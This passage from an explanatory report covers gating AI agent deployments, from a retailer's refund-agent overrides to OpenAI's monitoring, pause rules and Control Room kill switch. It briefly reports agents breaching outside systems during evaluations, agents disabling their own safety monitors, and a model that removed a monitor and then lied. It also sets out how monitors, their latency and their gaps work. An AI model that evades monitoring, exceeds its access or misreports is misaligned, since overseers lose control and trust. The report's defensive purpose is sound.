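| Second person | A payments engineer, who confirms that the other four controls passed today |
| Stated reason | The feed is broken, and a fraud analyst will read the refund totals every half-hour until it works |
| Narrow scope | This release only, without the monitor only, with a $50 refund cap, no discount codes and $5,000 of refunds in total |
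| Automatic expiry | Friday at 18:00, when the refund credential lapses unless the monitor has passed |
| Later review | Within five working days, by somebody who took no part |

The approver should be someone who would be worse off if the agent lost money. A commercial director with a weekend sales target would be a poor choice, however senior.

Requiring a second approver makes it harder to get an override just because one manager is tired. Wang recommends dual control, meaning separate approvers, for agents' actions in areas such as payments and access rights. Both approvers can still give in to the same chief executive, but their names are then on record.

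A written reason for an override is useful only if it includes something that someone can check. If the form offers a list of reasons, busy people will pick any that lets them proceed, as some hospital staff apparently did. The retailer should ask which control is missing, what will replace it and why a smaller launch won't do, since "Black Friday" alone explains none of these.

Limiting an override's scope and duration reduces the damage if the approvers are wrong. The payment service enforces the $5,000 total, so the agent can't refund more than that before Friday evening even if the analyst misses everything. In Wang's design, a human approval covers one exact action and lapses if the target, the policy or the agent's session changes. The same rule would cancel the retailer's override if a developer edited the prompt on Wednesday. Wang also treats an attempt to extend approvals to 30 days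 as weakening the controls, which requires a separate review. Otherwise a team could keep renewing a one-day exception until January, and the agent would run unmonitored all winter without anyone having decided that it should.

The review after an override should establish whether the block was correct and whether the override was justified. If the block was false, somebody has to fix the check, or the team will keep asking for the same override.

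Commercial tools supply parts of this. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes how a customer can start software that Google's deployment gate would otherwise block, and how each override is automatically recorded in the audit log. The log helps reviewers afterwards but doesn't slow anyone down at the time of the override, so the retailer would need to restrict who may use the feature.

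An override can also be too slow. The four patients in Philadelphia waited because the stop was designed to be inconvenient. A retailer could face a similar delay if fraudsters have found a flaw and the gate blocks the fix. Waiting to reach the head of fraud at 3 a.m. might then do more harm than skipping the check. The retailer can let one engineer on call release a change that only removes tools, lowers a limit or restores a version that the gate has already approved. Changes that give the agent more power would still need two people to approve them.

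### Launching without refunds

On Tuesday, the retailer can instead launch a version of the agent that answers questions but can't issue refunds or discount codes, and add those tools once the monitor works. This version needs only the filter, the action log and the stop switch, all of which passed.

In the earlier example of a faulty refund cap, most of the cost of waiting was wages for temporary staff. If 70% of customers only want to know where their parcel is, the limited agent saves about 70% of those wages.

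| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Full launch with the faulty cap | $100,000 |
| No launch until January | $60,000 |
| Launch without refunds until January | $18,000 |

The reduced launch is also easier to approve. The approver who compared a $20,000 share of the loss with the $60,000 cost of delay would now compare that share with $18,000, and so would narrowly prefer the safer choice. The product manager still gets to launch on Thursday, which may matter more to her than the refund tool.

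These savings depend on preparation. The limited version needs its own prompt and must pass the gate separately, and Tuesday afternoon is late to start on either. The retailer also needs to agree before the freeze that switching to the full version is a permitted change. Otherwise, even if the monitor starts working on Monday, the retailer can't switch until January. Temporary staff must be available to answer the other 30% of questions.

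A reduced launch can't make up for a missing filter, log or stop switch, and the agent can still give customers wrong information. If a cap or monitor is missing, though, a reduced launch is usually better than an override, because it removes the agent's ability to pay out money instead of relying on an analyst to notice the losses. The retailer could reasonably require the team to consider a reduced launch before anyone asks for an override.

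### Observe, warn, then block

If a gate starts blocking on its first day, its mistakes will surface when they do the most harm. Wang recommends introducing controls on agents' actions in stages, beginning much as Square did, with recording and then warnings. Next, the system holds high-impact actions until somebody approves them. Later stages add dual control and quarantine, which restricts or blocks such actions when the evidence is incomplete. The last stage exports evidence to outsiders such as auditors.

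Wang proposes this order based on experience with the product and doesn't test it. Wang also acknowledges that the product's local hook for a coding agent still runs in observe mode, for convenience during normal development. Wang warns against presenting a system that only observes as one that can block.

For the retailer, the stages might run like this:

1. **Observe, from August.** The gate runs on every release and records what it would have decided. The team investigates each refusal and repairs the checks that were wrong.
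2. **Warn, from mid-September.** Developers see the result and can continue. The retailer tries out the override form on real cases.
3. **Block, from October.** The refund cap's probes go first, because they give a yes-or-no answer. The filter test follows once its false-block rate is low enough.

Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization* has a dry-run mode for the first stage, which lists the deployments that a policy would have blocked. A few weeks of releases give only a rough idea of the false-block rate. At three releases a week, the gate would check 24 releases in eight weeks, and even if it wrongly blocked none of them, the 95% upper bound on its false-block rate would be about 12%. The retailer can learn more by also running the gate every hour on the version already in service. Twelve days of hourly runs gives nearly 300 results, which is enough to find checks that fail at random, but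 not checks that would wrongly fail an unusual release.

The warning stage should be short. Clinicians dismiss up to 95% of alerts immediately, according to figures from the hard-stop review team quoted by TechTarget. Developers who spend three months clicking past the gate's warnings will be used to ignoring them by the time it starts to block.

Google's experience is a reason to skip the early stages in some cases. It introduced deployment checks on its own systems with a dry run, which exposed existing problems such as outdated software. But Google Cloud says its operations team then spent more time fixing issues than preventing them, and that it now typically starts with enforcement for new projects. Google sells the resulting product and gives no figures, but the distinction makes sense because an old system may depend on something the gate would refuse, whereas blocking a new agent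 doesn't affect any customers. The retailer could enforce the gate on its new agent from the first installation in staging, months before the launch, and reserve an initial observation period for agents already in service.

### Measuring whether the gate works

Suppose that after a year the retailer has submitted 150 releases and the gate has blocked 20. Reviewers conclude that 14 of those blocks were false and 6 were correct. Staff overrode 10 blocks, 8 false and 2 correct. A survey of the 40 agents in service finds 3 running without a control they need.

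| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides ÷ blocks | 10 of 20, or 50% |
| Override rate for correct blocks | Overrides of correct blocks ÷ correct blocks | 2 of 6, or 33% |
| False-block rate | False blocks ÷ sound releases | 14 of 144, or 9.7% |
| Live agents without controls | Agents missing a required control ÷ agents in service | 3 of 40, or 7.5% |

The overall override rate is the easiest figure to collect and to misread. The system is designed to let people override false blocks, so a rate of 50% could be fine. The worrying cases are the 2 correct blocks that people overrode. Hospitals have the same difficulty with their alerts. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews, of which 10 reported how often people overrode alerts but only 3 reported whether the overrides were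 appropriate.

Google Cloud logs a break-glass event whenever someone uses the override, even if the release would have passed without it. A firm that counts every such event as a violation will overstate how often its releases break the rules.

To calculate the false-block rate, someone outside the launching team has to judge afterwards whether each block was correct. A tired team may withdraw a sound release, just as a doctor may give up on a drug that the patient needs, so a withdrawal doesn't prove that the release was faulty. The figure of 144 sound releases also assumes that the gate missed no faulty ones. The retailer can test this assumption each month by submitting a release in staging with one control deliberately switched off. After twelve correct refusals in a row, the upper bound on the share of faulty releases that the gate misses would still be 22%, so more frequent trials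 would be better.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, but nobody has yet validated this measure. The retailer could track how often the team repaired the control after a correct block. With only 6 correct blocks a year, a trend would take years to show, so managers would learn more by reading all 6 cases.

The share of live agents without controls is the hardest measure to collect and the most informative about safety. The first three measures cover only releases that reach the gate, so they would look excellent even if every team bypassed it. The retailer has to measure this share on the running systems, by probing each agent's controls and searching for unregistered agents. If 3 of 40 agents lack a control, the retailer then needs to find out why in each case, because an expired override, a setting that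 drifted after launch and an agent that never went through the gate need different repairs.

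## How AI companies and laws make deployment conditional on safeguards

The retailer gets its model from a developer that has already decided to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that make a model's release conditional on safeguards. These documents deal with much larger dangers than overpaid refunds, and people, rather than programs, apply them. In 2026, OpenAI also began building something closer to an automated gate for its own research computers, after finding that its safeguards covered its products but not some of its experiments.

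### What OpenAI requires before a release

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High could make an existing route to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical could open a new route, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

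Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who set the launch date can therefore overrule the advice. Some of OpenAI's earlier disputed releases had the same weakness.

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets Californian and European rules. It covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

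Two of OpenAI's practices would suit a smaller firm. The company has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which is a human version of failing closed. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. The retailer could write, for example, that its filter's miss rate is acceptable as long as the agent handles fewer than 20,000 claims a week. This condition is more informative than an expiry date because it identifies what the retailer needs to monitor.

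The deployment decision is still what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement. This is reasonable for deciding whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, since no single test settles that question, but it leaves the decision as vulnerable to deadline pressure as any other manual sign-off.

The conditions are least developed for agents that evade their controls. In 2025 OpenAI listed "undermining safeguards" among the areas where it still had to develop advanced tests. The 2026 framework has tiers for loss of control, and the middle one includes a model that can reliably evade monitoring. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The framework also applies mainly to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal use only in some cases.

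### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

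Anthropic's main reason was competitive: if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses some of its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic also argued that evaluations often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that a single company could not meet some of the highest security requirements.

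Anthropic's new policy relies more on publication. Its Frontier Safety Roadmaps set out planned safety work, and its Risk Reports assess the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. Outsiders can criticise a published report, but the report doesn't block a release.

The old rule required Anthropic to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but the new one requires a pause only if Anthropic is also well ahead of other developers. If three developers without adequate safeguards were within two months of each other and all followed the new rule, none would have to pause, because none would have a significant lead. Yet each might have been willing to stop if the other two did. Anthropic can fairly reply that its old promise couldn't make the others stop, but the new rule is least likely to require a pause when the race is closest, which is probably when a company is most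 tempted to neglect safety.

A milder clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

The argument from competition doesn't apply to the retailer. Delaying its agent until January doesn't make its rivals' agents more dangerous, and the retailer itself bears most of the losses from a broken refund cap.

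### Safeguards that covered products but not experiments

During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies uneven coverage as one cause.

OpenAI protected its models in customer use with several safeguards, including a system prompt, a production harness, an automated reviewer of the agent's actions, and classifiers that look for dangerous content. It did not apply these safeguards to the July evaluations. It also did not run its monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working, for signs of misbehaviour, although these monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents.

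OpenAI reduced safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do, and it couldn't measure how well a model attacks if the model refused to. This justifies removing refusals and filters for the test, but not removing a monitor that only watches. If OpenAI had kept separate lists of required controls for products and evaluations, the evaluation list could have omitted the filter and still required the monitor.

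OpenAI later estimated what the missing safeguards would have done:

- With the production harness and system prompt of ChatGPT, the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure in this kind of evaluation can fall more than 100-fold.
- The automated reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in a set of runs from the incident.
- The monitors that OpenAI had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

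OpenAI said in a September post, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), that it believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident.

These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company had an interest in showing that its products were safer than its experiments. A 100-fold drop is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. For example, if the production prompt cut the rate of infrastructure compromise from one run in ten to one in a thousand, 1,000 independent runs with the prompt would still have about a 63% chance of at least one compromise.

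The estimate about the alert describes the monitors of August. During the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this behaviour, so the estimate may be too favourable if the tested version included those improvements. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. An internal team had noticed an agent with disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance.

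Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that misconfigured evaluations had let Anthropic's models reach real organisations' systems.

A gate that runs only before a release to customers would not have applied to either company's evaluations, because neither company was launching a product. The retailer could make the same mistake if it turned off the monitor and used a live payment credential while testing how its agent handles fraud. Its gate should therefore depend on what an agent can access, regardless of what the team calls the run.

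### Which work OpenAI must monitor

On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work with Astra, a more capable model it had not yet released, if the work did not meet its strengthened security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the wider rules that followed. The rules refer to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, and use an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the lower limit.

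| Work in which a model uses tools | Reasoning monitors before the incident | Monitoring required from August |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | On many of the largest runs | All runs with models at Sol's level or above |
| Evaluations | Not on the July cybersecurity evaluations | All evaluations of models at Sol's level or above |
| Internal coding agents | On a significant majority of use | All use of Astra |
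| Other tasks | Not on all of them | All use of Astra |

The new requirement in the August rules therefore didn't cover some agents. For example, an internal coding agent running on Sol didn't need a monitor under this rule, although most had one.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's tool actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

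This rule, unlike the Challenger review, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so the work stops if the evidence is still unclear after half an hour.

But the two half-hours could add up to an hour, in which the retailer's agent can issue 1,200 refunds. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

OpenAI estimates that safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference (running a model to produce output) that the company monitors. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, the overall increase would be about 10%. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the overall increase.

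On 1 September OpenAI applied the reasoning behind these rules to release decisions. A model with advanced cybersecurity abilities can cause harm even if no user wants it to, so OpenAI expects its safeguards to detect and contain the model's own unauthorised actions during development as well as after release. OpenAI acknowledged to Axios' readers in the same post that limits on Astra's cybersecurity abilities also block some of its customers' legitimate defensive work.

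### How paused work restarted

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most capable models on research computers wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code. OpenAI says its staff then reviewed the paused research jobs, such as training runs and evaluations, one at a time and decided whether each could safely resume.

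By 18 August some work had restarted, but a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more isolated environments. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

Deciding workload by workload is slower than lifting a pause for everything, but it prevents a badly protected job from being approved because another job is well protected. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because the results help it decide about everything else. But safety work isn't always the least risky, and the July incident began in evaluations that OpenAI ran partly to choose safeguards.

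OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause, involving a model trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI withdrew access after the model behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use that the company's deployment tests had missed. Before restoring access, staff wrote new tests based on those failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

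OpenAI then switched on the new safeguards and replayed a small set of the cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity and restored limited access.

A replay is a good test for a restart because it uses real failures. The retailer could replay every conversation in which a customer talked its agent into a bad refund. But a replay can't show how the safeguards handle a new kind of failure, and OpenAI warns that a model may not repeat the same action when staff replay a case. The company also gives no count of the cases or the misses.

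OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face breach. It had built careful safeguards for everyday use of one internal model but ran its cybersecurity evaluations without them.

A second broad pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to The Insider's November report in Russian, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

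### Safety cases for research jobs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence, of the kind already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries, since each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied.

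A safety case requires an argument as well as a list of working controls. Suppose the retailer claims that a person can stop its agent before a fraud ring takes more than $50,000. Its argument would be that the monitor sends an alert when refunds reach $10,000 in an hour, and the person on call answers within ten minutes. In that time the agent can issue at most 200 refunds, at 20 a minute, and each is capped at $200. At most another $40,000 could therefore go out before the person presses the stop switch, for a total of $50,000.

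Each step of the argument needs its own evidence. The argument is weakest at the retailer's ten-minute wait for a human reply, which accounts for four-fifths of the loss in the sum. The case also fails if the agent can pay 40 refunds a minute on Black Friday, even though every control would still pass its probes.

In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had launched software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

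Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that, in response, OpenAI planned to demand that each category of workload have a safety case covering how it is monitored, and to shut down automatically any workload that failed to comply. OpenAI had already updated Auto-Review, the automated reviewer it requires for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, to block attempts to disable monitoring.

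Approving categories saves a lot of work, because a hundred similar evaluations can share one safety case. But if a researcher adds internet access to one of the hundred, that run may no longer fit the safety case, even though it still has the category's approval. To catch this, a program would have to compare each run's tools and permissions with the ones the safety case assumes, much as the retailer's gate derives a risk tier from the manifest.

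### Control Room

By November OpenAI had put part of this plan into operation. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and that can stop one within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room.
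2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, it sends Control Room a termination request. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests.

The 35-second delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent answers instead of checking each request afresh. It works like the delay in the retailer's lease. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

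OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers write their own code for each job and change it often, so a safeguard in that code could easily disappear. Every job needs the engine, and there are fewer routes through it. Control Room also fails closed, refusing all requests if the service is down. The Insider reported that in early November this mode already applied to research on frontier models, and that OpenAI was extending it to the rest within days. The company also keeps checking for models that run outside the system.

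Control Room stops a model from producing more output, but this doesn't undo anything the agent has already started. If the agent has started a program that copies files, the program doesn't need the model and may keep running, so somebody has to stop it separately.

The speed of the switch also matters less than the speed of the decision to use it. The model stops within 35 seconds if a monitor sends the termination request itself, but if the decision waits for people under the August rules, an hour may pass before the request is sent.

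These accounts only partly confirm the October plan. According to Raj, OpenAI now requires every research job that runs a model as an agent to link to an approved safety case. The reports describe automatic termination when a monitor finds a problem, but they do not establish that OpenAI automatically terminates a job because its safety case is missing or inadequate, so that part is best treated as a plan.

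The requirement also applies to research, where coverage had failed, and not to OpenAI's whole business. The company serves customers from a more centralised system that has its own way to take models down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out a separate approach for each stage: isolated environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment for external release.

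### Outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI says their first assessments will complement its safety cases. Apollo, for example, is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

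The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

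The assessors could find an error in a safety case that OpenAI's own reviewers missed because they made the same mistake. But the assessors' main output is a report, and a report published months after a job starts can't block it. The assessors' findings could block a job only if OpenAI made a favourable assessment a condition for approval.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal gate. It sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before a provider can put such a system on the market, it must manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. It must then complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and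 sign a declaration.

For most uses on the Act's list, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It may use automated tests as evidence, but the Act doesn't require a program that blocks deployment when a test fails. A human oversight function could pass the assessment and stop working months later. To address this, the Act requires monitoring after sale and a new assessment when the provider substantially modifies the system, which is similar to the retailer's rule about material changes.

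The EU has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The retailer's agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because answering customers and refunding parcels aren't on the list of high-risk uses. The retailer would still have to tell European customers that they are dealing with an AI, unless that's obvious. If the retailer later let the agent decide who may buy on credit, the stricter duties could apply.

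In the United States, state laws on frontier models apply to companies that develop the largest models, not to businesses that use them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet this law. A developer whose framework rules out releasing models above a certain level of risk can therefore break the law by releasing one. But the state doesn't set the risk threshold, and the developer can amend its framework.

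New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban and follows California's approach, under which developers publish frameworks and report serious incidents. Even under the ban, a developer couldn't have relied on a program to judge whether a risk was unreasonable.

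According to *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, a report from the little-known site The Vanguard USA, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for handling incidents in which advanced AI agents break out of their operators' controls. The agencies advise operators to test and attack their control measures before deploying them, and to send any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway.

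The European, Californian and New York laws all depend on documented processes, and none requires an automated gate. After an incident, a regulator could ask a developer why it had recorded a monitor as on when it was off. But none of these laws would make the retailer test its refund cap before the agent starts issuing refunds.
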